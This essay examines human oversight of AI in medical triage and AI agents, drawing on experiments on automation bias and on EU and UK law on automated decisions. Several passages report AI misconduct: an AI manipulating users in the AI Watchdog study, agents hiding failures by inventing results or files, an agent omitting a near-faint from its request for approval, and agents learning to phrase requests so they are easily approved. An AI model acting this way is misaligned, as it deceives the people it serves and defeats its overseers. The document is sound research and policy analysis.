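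In medicine, an explanation that the reader can't test may do little to help them disagree with the model. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) cites a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations didn't fully restore their accuracy. Some evidence also suggests that explanations persuade people regardless of merit. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

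Like the label, a confidence figure such as "60% sure" doesn't reflect the man's sweat, though it could still be useful at the triage desk if it prompted the nurse to look up. When Buçinca and colleagues added the AI's stated confidence to its explanation in cases where it was uncertain, people did no better than with the explanation alone.

Presenting the AI's output as a description instead of a recommendation may be more effective. Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental-health crisis. Both groups' decisions showed no bias without AI, but they chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men when a biased system recommended what to do. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the system's advice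 came as a descriptive flag.

That study is large and encouraging, but it tested the easier case, in which people were right to ignore the advice. Its participants were already unbiased, so they lost nothing by ignoring the biased flags. A format that makes wrong advice easy to ignore might do the same to correct advice, even when a nurse needs to act on it, such as when the software correctly flags an internal bleed she can't see.

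### Warnings and nudges

An easier measure is to tell people that the system makes mistakes, which a hospital could do by editing its training slides in an afternoon. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, participants classified images of invented tissue samples with the help of an AI, and only the wording used to describe its accuracy varied. People who read that it was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than people who read that it was right 80% of the time.

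Their third experiment shows how little a warning may achieve while the AI's answer is on the screen. The simulated AI was always wrong about one type of sample, which people could classify easily on their own. After 60 samples, everyone classified another 25 with no AI. The error rates for the type of sample that the AI got wrong were:

| Group | First 60 samples | Next 25, no AI |
|---|---|---|
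| Warned, with AI | 32% | 15% |
| Not warned, with AI | 35% | 24% |
| Warned, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

While people had the AI, the warning made a difference of only three points, which chance could easily produce with about 80 people in each group. The nine-point difference afterwards is about twice its standard error. The warning may therefore have done more to stop people learning to repeat the AI's mistake than to stop them accepting it.

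The last column also matters for the nurse's independence, because people who had worked with the faulty AI kept making its error after they stopped using it. If, for a year, the triage software has been sending grey, sweating patients to the waiting room, she may do the same when the software is down.

Another drawback of a general warning is that it applies equally to correct and incorrect labels. *AI Watchdog* tested warnings that appeared when they were needed. Its 150 participants chatted with an AI that used manipulative techniques to steer them, for instance towards a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, while a second program monitored the conversation. Participants with no protection took 71.7% of the choices the AI steered them towards, compared with 53.7% for those who saw a warning they could dismiss. Those who had to write a reply to the warning, another kind of cognitive forcing,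 took 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either other group.

Participants rarely reported the manipulation, even when the warnings changed their choices, and 80% never flagged a manipulative message. So a warning may protect someone who couldn't say what was wrong, but it may not help a hospital that wants nurses to report faults. *AI Watchdog* also points out that a program that changes people's choices without making them more aware is itself a kind of persuasion, and says someone independent should audit it.

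*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested giving physicians a separate warning for each case. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each score was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

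Blinded reviewers scored the second group's diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the effect could be anything from slight to very useful. In the team's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, although that trial involved an older model and different physicians.

The word "nudge" understates what these physicians received, because a red light is new information about the case, in effect a second opinion from three other models. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

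Suppose triage software is wrong about 50 patients in 1,000, and a light like this turns red for 35 of the 50 wrong labels and 95 of the 950 right ones (invented figures). The nurse can concentrate on the 130 patients with a red light, of whom 27% have a wrong label, compared with 5% of all 1,000. But the other 15 patients with wrong labels have a green light, so both the label and the light give her a reason to leave them alone. The sweating man could well be among them, because none of the models has seen him. Researchers planted the errors in the trial, and models may catch planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

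### A second reader, and practice without the system

If the label sways the nurse's judgement, the hospital can have a second reader who hasn't seen the label assess the patient from scratch. If the reader's category differs from the label, the hospital reviews the case again. The argument for this rests more on logic than on trials. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends a second human check for consequential actions but reports no experiment on it.

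If a nurse assessed 10,000 patients without seeing the software's ratings, she would expose 85% of its errors, on the invented figures used earlier, which assume that the two err independently. The hospital would have to pay for 10,000 extra assessments and settle 1,850 disagreements, most of them caused by her mistakes. It would make more sense to have her assess only the patients for whom a wrong "low risk" rating would do the most harm, such as older people with chest or stomach pain.

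The blinding also has to work in practice. She will know the software's label if she reads its summary or finds the man sitting among the low-urgency patients.

Every measure so far assumes that people can still do the job themselves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this becomes less true over time because "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the cases left to the operator are the rare and difficult ones that demand the most skill.

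The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence they offer for AI is weaker than the slogan implies. They cite early measurements of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and self-reports from programmers who find it hard to stay attentive while supervising coding agents. But writing an essay with AI isn't the same as overseeing an AI system, and programmers who feel duller don't necessarily catch fewer errors. Spatola says his own experiments found that people who got direct answers came to rely on them more, and then missed even obvious errors when the system went wrong, but his article gives no figures. Vicente and Matute's results are firmer, but they show people picking up a new mistake rather than losing an old skill.

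Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, either in exercises or by rotating between assisted and unassisted work. They don't say how often, and the right amount probably differs between listening to hearts and reading contracts. If the software is good, unassisted shifts also deprive patients of its help.

The hospital could avoid most of that drawback by hiding the label until the nurse has judged, perhaps for one patient in ten. She would get her practice, and those patients would still get the software's opinion a minute later. Once the outcomes were known, she could also compare her own accuracy with the software's for the first time. That comparison may be a better reason for judging first than any protection it gives in the moment.

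### Approving what an agent does

So far, the nurse has had one label per patient. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching records, sending messages and changing files, and may ask a person's permission along the way. Suppose the telephone service installs an agent that questions callers, books appointments and closes cases. After talking to the man, it sends the nurse a request: "Caller has mild indigestion and no warning signs. Close the case?" The agent has left out his near-faint, and the nurse must judge its request from its own account of the call.

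Mitchell and colleagues argue that a user who receives such requests has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them, so she relies on shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. After many harmless requests, the user stops paying close attention, a problem called approval fatigue. If developers then count her approvals as evidence of success and train on them, the agent may learn to write requests that are easy to approve. That last step is a prediction, but it follows the same logic as the training on human ratings described earlier.

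Agents can also misreport their own work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failure at a task by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources or making up files.

An approval rate, like an override rate, is informative only when someone knows which requests were bad.

Volume alone can make careful review impossible. Suppose an organisation runs 50 agents, each taking 20 actions an hour, and sends a tenth of the actions for approval:

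- 50 agents × 20 actions = 1,000 actions an hour
- a tenth of 1,000 = 100 requests an hour
- 3,600 seconds ÷ 100 requests = 36 seconds each

One reviewer therefore has 36 seconds per request if she never takes a break. In practice she has less, because requests arrive unevenly, and if she needs the full 36 seconds for each, she will fall further behind whenever several come at once. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can do 20 an hour. The organisation would need at least five reviewers, or it would have to send 2% of actions for approval instead of 10%.

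A reviewer who never tires still sees only the decisions the agent asks about. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset. This may be sensible, but it changes which people the analysis describes, and the agent might never mention it to the user.

### Fewer requests, fixed limits and outside evidence

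A person who can't check everything well can check fewer things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that nobody can approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The telephone agent could look up opening hours without asking, but would need the nurse's permission to close a case.

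This works only if something correctly identifies which actions are consequential. Closing a case looks like an administrative step that anyone can reverse with a click, but if a seriously ill man has been told not to worry, the effects may be irreversible within hours. If the agent decides which actions are consequential, the nurse is again relying on the judgement she is supposed to check.

The Singapore document also proposes that developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable if they judge reliability by checking the results of the actions people approved. If they go by the approval rate instead, an agent will look reliable when tired overseers approve nearly everything, and developers will then require even fewer approvals.

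Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone's attention at the time. The service could decide that the agent may not close the case of a caller over 60 with stomach pain until a nurse has spoken to him. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that such rules should be checked when an agent tries to use a tool, such as a database or an email account. The check should confirm that the action falls within what a particular person delegated, not just that the agent has a password. They want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards, but conclude that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three.

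Unlike a tired reviewer, a well-built limit isn't affected by how a request is worded. If the rule depends on the caller's age and complaint, writing "mild indigestion and no warning signs" won't get the case closed. The agent must not be the only source of those facts, though, because the rule won't apply if the agent records the man's complaint as "general enquiry".

Limits on individual actions also miss harm that builds up from permitted steps. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many actions among the main unsolved problems. An agent that may refund up to £50 without asking can give away £50,000 in 1,000 refunds, each of which will pass the check.

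The remaining option is to keep the human decision but change the evidence the person sees. The telephone agent's request could appear beside the caller's own words, including "I nearly passed out this morning". For longer tasks, someone has to find the relevant lines first, and Sun and colleagues tested software for this. Their method collects evidence from an agent's files and logs, groups it by activity using fixed rules rather than a language model, and links each item to its source. A language model then reads the result and lists decisions that the user should verify.

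One of their experiments shows why the programmers' shortcut is risky. The researchers made 500 small changes to working software, each of which altered what the program did but still passed its existing tests. In their example, a program that had accepted only exact matches as correct now also accepted answers with a similar meaning, so its scores no longer meant the same thing. A reviewer who saw "all tests passed" would have been correctly informed about the tests but not warned that the program's behavior had changed.

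Another test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. Eight models saw only what happened before the objection and had to identify the decision that needed checking. Organising the evidence improved the scores of seven models, but the best score was only 0.52 out of 1. The monitors were all models, so the results don't show whether people decide better with the evidence in front of them. They do suggest that a reviewer who checks only what the monitor points out will miss many decisions that need checking.

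The evidence is also only partly independent of the agent. The logs include the agent's own messages as well as the results its tools returned. Tool results are harder for it to slant, but it chose which tools to run.

### Do people keep their authority this way?

Supporters of these alternatives can argue that approving a request every 36 seconds never gave reviewers useful authority. When the service's senior nurses spend an afternoon deciding which cases an agent may close, they have time, colleagues to argue with, and records of past mistakes, with no caller waiting and no agent presenting its case. Their decision still applies at four in the morning, when a single reviewer would have clicked "approve". Asking that reviewer less often also gives her the time she needs to read the caller's words when the service does ask.

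The objection to these measures is that they give people authority over rules but take away their authority over what happens to this man. A rule covers only the dangers its writers thought of. A 58-year-old caller with the same symptoms falls outside it, so no one will look at his case. In Baum and Laux's terms, the nurse goes from being a gate for most cases to being at best a switch, and she can't intervene in a case she never sees. She also loses the routine work that taught her to recognize an unusual case, so she may be less able to judge the few requests that still reach her. The people who write the limits may not be nurses either. If the software company sets the limits as defaults and the service never changes them, the authority moves to people who never speak to patients.

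The first argument seems stronger where the volume is around 100 requests an hour, because approving each one then protects almost nobody and still leaves a reviewer to take the blame. It is weaker for a service with two agents and a nurse who has ten minutes per request, and she should probably keep approving them. For the larger service, much depends on whether the nurses themselves can quickly tighten a limit when they find a case it missed. To find such cases, someone also has to keep reading a random sample of the conversations that the agent closed without asking for approval.

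## What the law means by human oversight

A telephone service that wants an AI agent to close most cases without a nurse's approval has to check whether the law allows it. In Europe, two sets of rules apply. Data protection law restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so it matters whether a person took enough part in each one. The EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, whether a person or the software makes the final decision.

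### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

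In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by hiring someone to click "approve". The case (C-634/21) concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and passed the scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank decided on the loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. In this case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in which SCHUFA had no duty to explain the score and the bank was unable to explain it.

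Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, take the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible for it has real power to decide otherwise. The case involved two separate companies, so it's less clear how the ruling applies to a hospital that runs its own triage software, where a missing explanation is less of a worry. But if the nurse nearly always follows the software's label, the label determines how long a patient waits in much the same way as a credit score determines whether someone gets a loan.

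It is hard to say how much reliance is too much, and counting how often people agree with the software won't settle it. The careful nurse in the earlier example looked at all 1,000 patients and overrode 50 labels, but still followed the software 95% of the time. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, reports that an external audit found the same 95% rate among these officers. That rate doesn't show whether they examined every case or none.

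The largest recent fine under Article 22 was for decisions that the Dutch regulator found to be fully automated, so it didn't have to decide how much human involvement would have been enough. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board of European data protection authorities, describes how Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or their ratings were too low, and deactivated the accounts permanently if ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed the fine, which came to almost 2% of its worldwide turnover for 2025, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

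### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The safeguards include telling people about automated decisions and letting them contest a decision and have a human review it.

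The Act also defines the crucial word. A decision counts as solely automated unless there was "meaningful human involvement" in making it. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained how it interprets this in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For the involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
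- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person has to do this for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because nobody has looked at the decisions outside the sample. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either. So if a nurse reads out the software's questions and enters the man's answers, but the software then sorts him by itself, the nurse has not taken a meaningful part in the decision.

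Under the draft, a system that only applies a rule someone has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, isn't making a decision. So if a service sets a fixed rule that its agent must pass every caller over 60 with stomach pain to a nurse, that is probably a human decision. If the agent weighs up the other callers' answers and closes their cases, those are probably automated decisions, even if a nurse reads a random sample of them afterwards.

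The more permissive British system may do little to help such a service, because the new Act keeps tight restrictions on automated decisions that use health data. The service would need the caller's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with either a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it. The right to contest a decision is also less useful to a sick caller than to an Uber driver, who knows that he has lost his account. A caller whose case the agent has closed may think he has indigestion until he collapses, and so see no reason to contest the decision before then.

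The consultation on the draft ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and the ICO indicated that a final version would follow in the summer. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* predicts that the code won't take effect until 2027, and in November Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described it as forthcoming. By then the ICO had also asked for evidence about AI agents and said it expected organisations to match approval thresholds to the risk of what an agent can do. Clearer guidance would be useful, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

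### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act separates the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, from the *deployer*, which uses it. For the triage screen, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer is able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

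- understand its capacities and limitations properly, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

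For triage software, a safe state presumably means that nurses can still sort patients after the software is stopped, which depends on their training as much as on the stop button.

Under Article 26, the hospital, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, though logs alone don't show that anyone exercised judgement.

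These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product safety law. It is also high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The duties for Annex III uses were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for products now begin on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives both new dates. Triage software that is also a medical device may come under the product rules as well.

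Until then, nobody can fine a hospital or its supplier for breaching Article 14 or 26. Afterwards, the maximum fine will be €15 million or, for a large company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Providers are also waiting for technical detail. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write harmonised standards, and a provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Laux and Ruschemeier, writing in 2025, found no published standard on oversight. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

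### The two nurses

Suppose a hospital nurse sees a patient, reads the software's "low risk" rating and has to choose a category before he goes anywhere. If she weighs what she sees and is free to disagree, the decision is hers under both EU and British data protection law. If the software files him as low risk unless she objects within a minute, whether the decision is hers can vary from one patient to the next. When someone calls her away, the next patient gets a category that nobody has reviewed. Under the ICO's draft, that decision is solely automated, even though the hospital's procedure includes a nurse.

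The telephone nurse has a button and the authority to use it, but she sees only a summary that leaves out the man's near-faint. In Britain she probably fails the last of the ICO's criteria, because she can't take account of information in the chat that she isn't shown. In the EU, the service would struggle to argue that she isn't drawing strongly on the software, since she has almost nothing else to draw on. Giving her the full chat might fix both problems.

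It would not guarantee that she could catch the system's mistakes. The ICO's last criterion concerns the data behind the decision, but the evidence that would help her most is evidence the system never had, such as the man's grey, sweating face. Even the nurse at the desk could meet that criterion by carefully rechecking his blood pressure without looking up at him.

Under the AI Act, the nurse at the desk needs a screen that makes the software's limits clear, for instance by listing its inputs. For the telephone nurse, a provider could satisfy much of Article 14 on paper by putting a notice about automation bias on her screen, explaining what "low risk" means, and giving her one button to reject the label and another to stop the software. She would still have no way to find the near-faint. Nothing on the Act's list explicitly requires that she have evidence the system didn't select. The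 better argument that the system fails Article 14 is that she can't monitor it for anomalies she can't see, so nobody is overseeing it effectively.

Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 requires only that a human be present in the chain of decision, while Article 14 requires her to be effective. On their view, a well-prepared overseer who can step in may protect people better than someone who has to approve everything. Their reading of the wording seems right, but SCHUFA has since made it less useful for companies to involve a person only formally. The two laws also create different incentives. Article 22's restrictions don't apply when a person is involved in the decision, so an organisation has a reason to exaggerate what she does. Under Article 14, it must give her the means to oversee the system whether or not she makes the decision.

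Complying with the AI Act doesn't guarantee compliance with the GDPR, or vice versa. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a hospital and its supplier could meet their duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still produce an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, if the nurse's choice rests decisively on the label. An office clerk who decides every case carefully could avoid making automated decisions under Article 22, even if the tool is too badly designed to comply with the AI Act.

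### Is awareness enough?

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. The term was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, and the drafting history doesn't explain why no other bias is mentioned. Laux and Ruschemeier object mainly that a person can be aware of a bias and still have it, and that the Act puts the duty to enable awareness on the company with less control over the causes of the bias.

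On the first, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a provider's measures have to reduce the bias and not just mention it. A provider could instead treat its duty as a notification requirement and add a sentence to the manual, but the experiments with warnings described earlier give only limited reason to think this would help. Laux and Ruschemeier's interpretation is sensible, but no court can have tested it because the duties don't yet apply.

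The second complaint is that Article 14 gives only the provider an explicit duty about automation bias, and Article 26 doesn't mention it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the hospital controls the nurse's workload, hours and training, and whether she gets into trouble for overriding, all of which can affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would interpret the "competence, training and authority" in Article 26 in light of Article 14, so that the hospital must deal with the causes it controls.

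The Act already partly links the two. Article 14 allows a provider to identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the instructions. If the instructions said that a nurse needs two minutes for each label, a hospital that gave her 20 seconds would break the law. But a company that sells its software by promising faster triage has little reason to write that instruction.

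Enforcement is harder still. If a regulator suspects that the telephone nurse deferred too readily, one wrong approval proves little, because careful people also make mistakes. Re-running her work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical evidence for now. A psychologist could examine what the nurse knew about the bias, or check the times of her decisions for signs that she wasn't paying attention.

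In some jobs, people also disagree about what the right answer was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider promises that its hiring software will select every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. The software then invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the output fails the provider's test. An overseer might still consider it fair, since with such small numbers one more invitation to a woman would remove the difference, and EU discrimination law doesn't simply adopt the provider's threshold. If the overseer lets the result stand, it's very hard to show whether she deferred to the software or used her own judgement.

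Pushing people to distrust the system can also cause errors. A provider worried about Article 14 might show so many warnings that nurses overrule labels they should have accepted. The hospital and its patients would bear the consequences. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may leave out algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust algorithms too much, because lawmakers chose to tolerate some human error in order to keep people in charge.

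They also identify a way around Article 14. A provider can decide that a system with a listed use isn't high-risk, for instance because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed and isn't meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. But a person who has already reached a judgement can still defer to the machine. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, which triage software probably does, so it matters more for other uses.

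### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS report lists assumptions about human oversight that organisations and lawmakers wrongly make. It explicitly offers no legal interpretation, but a hospital would have to make many of these assumptions to treat a name on a rota as oversight.

| Subject | What people wrongly assume |
|---|---|
| The technology | It will operate only in the conditions its designers expected. It will hand unusual cases to a person. |
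| People and machines together | Automation doesn't influence human judgement. A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. Overseers have the authority to decide. People and machines combined do better. Overseers have the controls they need to override. Explanations improve oversight. Oversight can make up for a system's faults. |
| The people | They know what to do. They are able to do it. They have the right intentions. |

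The assumption about unusual cases is especially risky for a telephone service, because an agent that fails to recognise an unusual case won't refer it to a nurse, however skilled she is. The EDPS gives the example of a Babylon Health symptom checker, used in a British National Health Service practice, that reportedly missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks.

Authority to override an algorithm can exist only on paper, as it did in Poland's job centres. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to people on welfare between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible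 for reviewing the notices. But their targets rewarded them for sending more notices, and many staff didn't review them properly.

An experiment by the Commission's research centre suggests that human oversight can fail to work as intended without such targets. About 1,400 hiring and lending professionals took part, and some received recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. Those who did were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

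These cases show that each assumption can fail, but the EDPS chose them because they were failures, so they don't show how often oversight works. The EDPS also warns that explanations can create false confidence, yet it recommends that systems explain their decisions, a tension it acknowledges.

In its most useful proposal, the EDPS calls for a "presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation would treat the system as if it were deciding alone, not just recommending, and arrange oversight accordingly. This is close in spirit to SCHUFA. For the telephone service, it would mean planning as if nobody read the summaries, and working out how else the service would find out that a man had nearly fainted.

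### The case for leaving out the detail

Lawmakers have good reason not to specify how oversight should work. The AI Act covers border control, exam marking and hospital triage, and a rule that suits one could be useless or harmful in another. Two minutes per case might be more than enough to check a photograph but far too little to read a chat. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that prescribing measures in advance for every use risks missing what matters in each, and the EDPS finds that no single model of oversight fits all systems.

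The evidence on what makes oversight work is also unsettled. The Act could have required every overseer to record her own judgement before seeing the machine's, but that measure helped people choosing ingredients for a meal and gave no detectable protection to doctors listening to hearts. Amending EU legislation takes years, whereas standards bodies can revise a technical standard more easily. On this view, the Act deliberately uses a demanding word, "effective", which standards bodies, regulators and courts can define more precisely as they learn more.

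This is a good defence of the Act's general wording, but it depends on someone supplying the detail. A hospital that bought triage software in 2025 faced a future duty, with no harmonised standard specifying how to meet it. Industries can also influence the bodies that write their standards, as Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge. And the argument from context doesn't explain why the Act names one bias and one remedy, awareness, when it could have required providers and deployers to reduce overreliance by whatever means work.

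Laux and Ruschemeier propose a middle course, in which the standards would refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with that research. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require such expensive testing for every high-risk system. A checklist based on the research would be cheaper. It could require a service to show its telephone nurse the caller's own words, but the service still wouldn't know from the checklist whether she notices that he nearly fainted.

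## Governing oversight versus documenting it

A hospital can pass a checklist like that and have accurate paperwork. Its log can show an inspector that the nurse at the desk approved "low risk" for the grey, sweating man at 2:07, but not whether she looked at him first.

*Documentation of oversight* means records showing that a review step existed or that a person approved an output. *Governance of oversight* means arrangements that test whether the review works and change the decision or the system when it doesn't. An outsider usually sees only the documentation, which helps distinguish real oversight from empty oversight only if the two would produce different records. When a system is usually right, careful and careless reviewers both approve almost everything, so their approval logs look nearly the same.

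### What a hundred approvals reveal

In a hypothetical example, triage software is right 99% of the time. An attentive nurse catches 80% of its errors, an inattentive one catches 10%, and neither rejects a correct label. The attentive nurse approves 99.2% of labels (all the correct ones and a fifth of the wrong ones), and the inattentive nurse approves 99.9%.

The attentive nurse has a 45% chance (0.992^100) of approving 100 labels in a row, and the inattentive nurse has a 90% chance. Such a run therefore halves the odds that the nurse is attentive. An inspector who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that she is attentive at about one in three.

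A log with no overrides is slight evidence that a nurse is not paying attention, but attentive nurses produce one almost half the time. The more accurate the software, the weaker this evidence becomes. If the software were right 99.9% of the time, 100 approvals in a row would lower the odds that she is attentive by only about 7%.

Suppose the hospital plants one *seeded error*, a label it knows to be wrong. An attentive nurse has an 80% chance of catching it and an inattentive nurse has a 10% chance, so a catch multiplies the odds that the nurse is attentive by 8. A miss multiplies those odds by 20% divided by 90%, or about 0.22.

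| What the inspector learns | Odds of "attentive" multiplied by | Chance she is attentive, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 approvals in a row | 0.50 | 33% |
| One seeded error missed | 0.22 | 18% |
| One seeded error caught | 8 | 89% |
| Three of five seeded errors caught | 25 | 96% |

One missed seeded error lowers the odds as much as about 214 approvals in a row would, and no number of approvals can raise them.

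An override could raise them. In this example, an override would be as informative as a caught seeded error, but only because neither nurse ever rejects a correct label. Real nurses sometimes reject correct labels, so someone has to find out which overrides were right.

The override rate is ambiguous even if every override is correct. Suppose a hospital's rate falls over a year from 0.8% of labels, the attentive nurse's rate, to 0.1%, the inattentive nurse's. The nurses may have become inattentive, or the software may have improved until it is wrong about only one label in 800, while the nurses still catch 80% of its mistakes. The log is the same in both cases, but seeded errors would distinguish them, because inattentive nurses would catch about 10% of the seeded errors and attentive nurses 80%. Setting a target for overrides would make the rate even less useful, since a nurse can meet the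 target by overriding patients' labels at random.

### What seeded errors can't show

A nurse who marks every patient as urgent will catch every wrong "low risk" label that the hospital plants as a test. The hospital therefore also has to count how often she rejects correct labels.

A hospital also needs more seeded errors than it might expect. The example had only two kinds of nurse, but a real nurse could catch any share of errors. If she catches eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If a team catches 40 out of 50, the interval runs from about 66% to 90%. Most hospitals could probably measure how well a triage desk catches errors, but not rank its nurses.

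The people who write the test can plant only errors they have thought of. If nobody at the telephone service has realised that its summaries leave out near-faints, nobody will plant that error, and the nurses could score 100% while missing every real omission of this kind. Planted errors may also be clumsier than real ones, or arrive at predictable times, so that nurses learn to recognise the test.

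A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the nurse is inattentive. If the service tests her with ten summaries that each omit a caller's near-faint, even the most attentive nurse would miss all ten if she saw only the summaries. The service should give her the callers' own words and test again before it disciplines anyone.

A wrong label at the desk could hurt a real patient, so the software would have to reveal that the label was planted as soon as the nurse had entered her category. The telephone service could use invented callers instead, although each one would take up time that a real caller could have used.

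An error can also survive after a reviewer catches it. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft went to the court anyway. He would have scored full marks on a test that checked only whether he spotted the false authorities.

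### 1.2 seconds per claim

In many American states, a health insurer must have one of its doctors review a claim before refusing payment on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna met that requirement for some routine tests and treatments.

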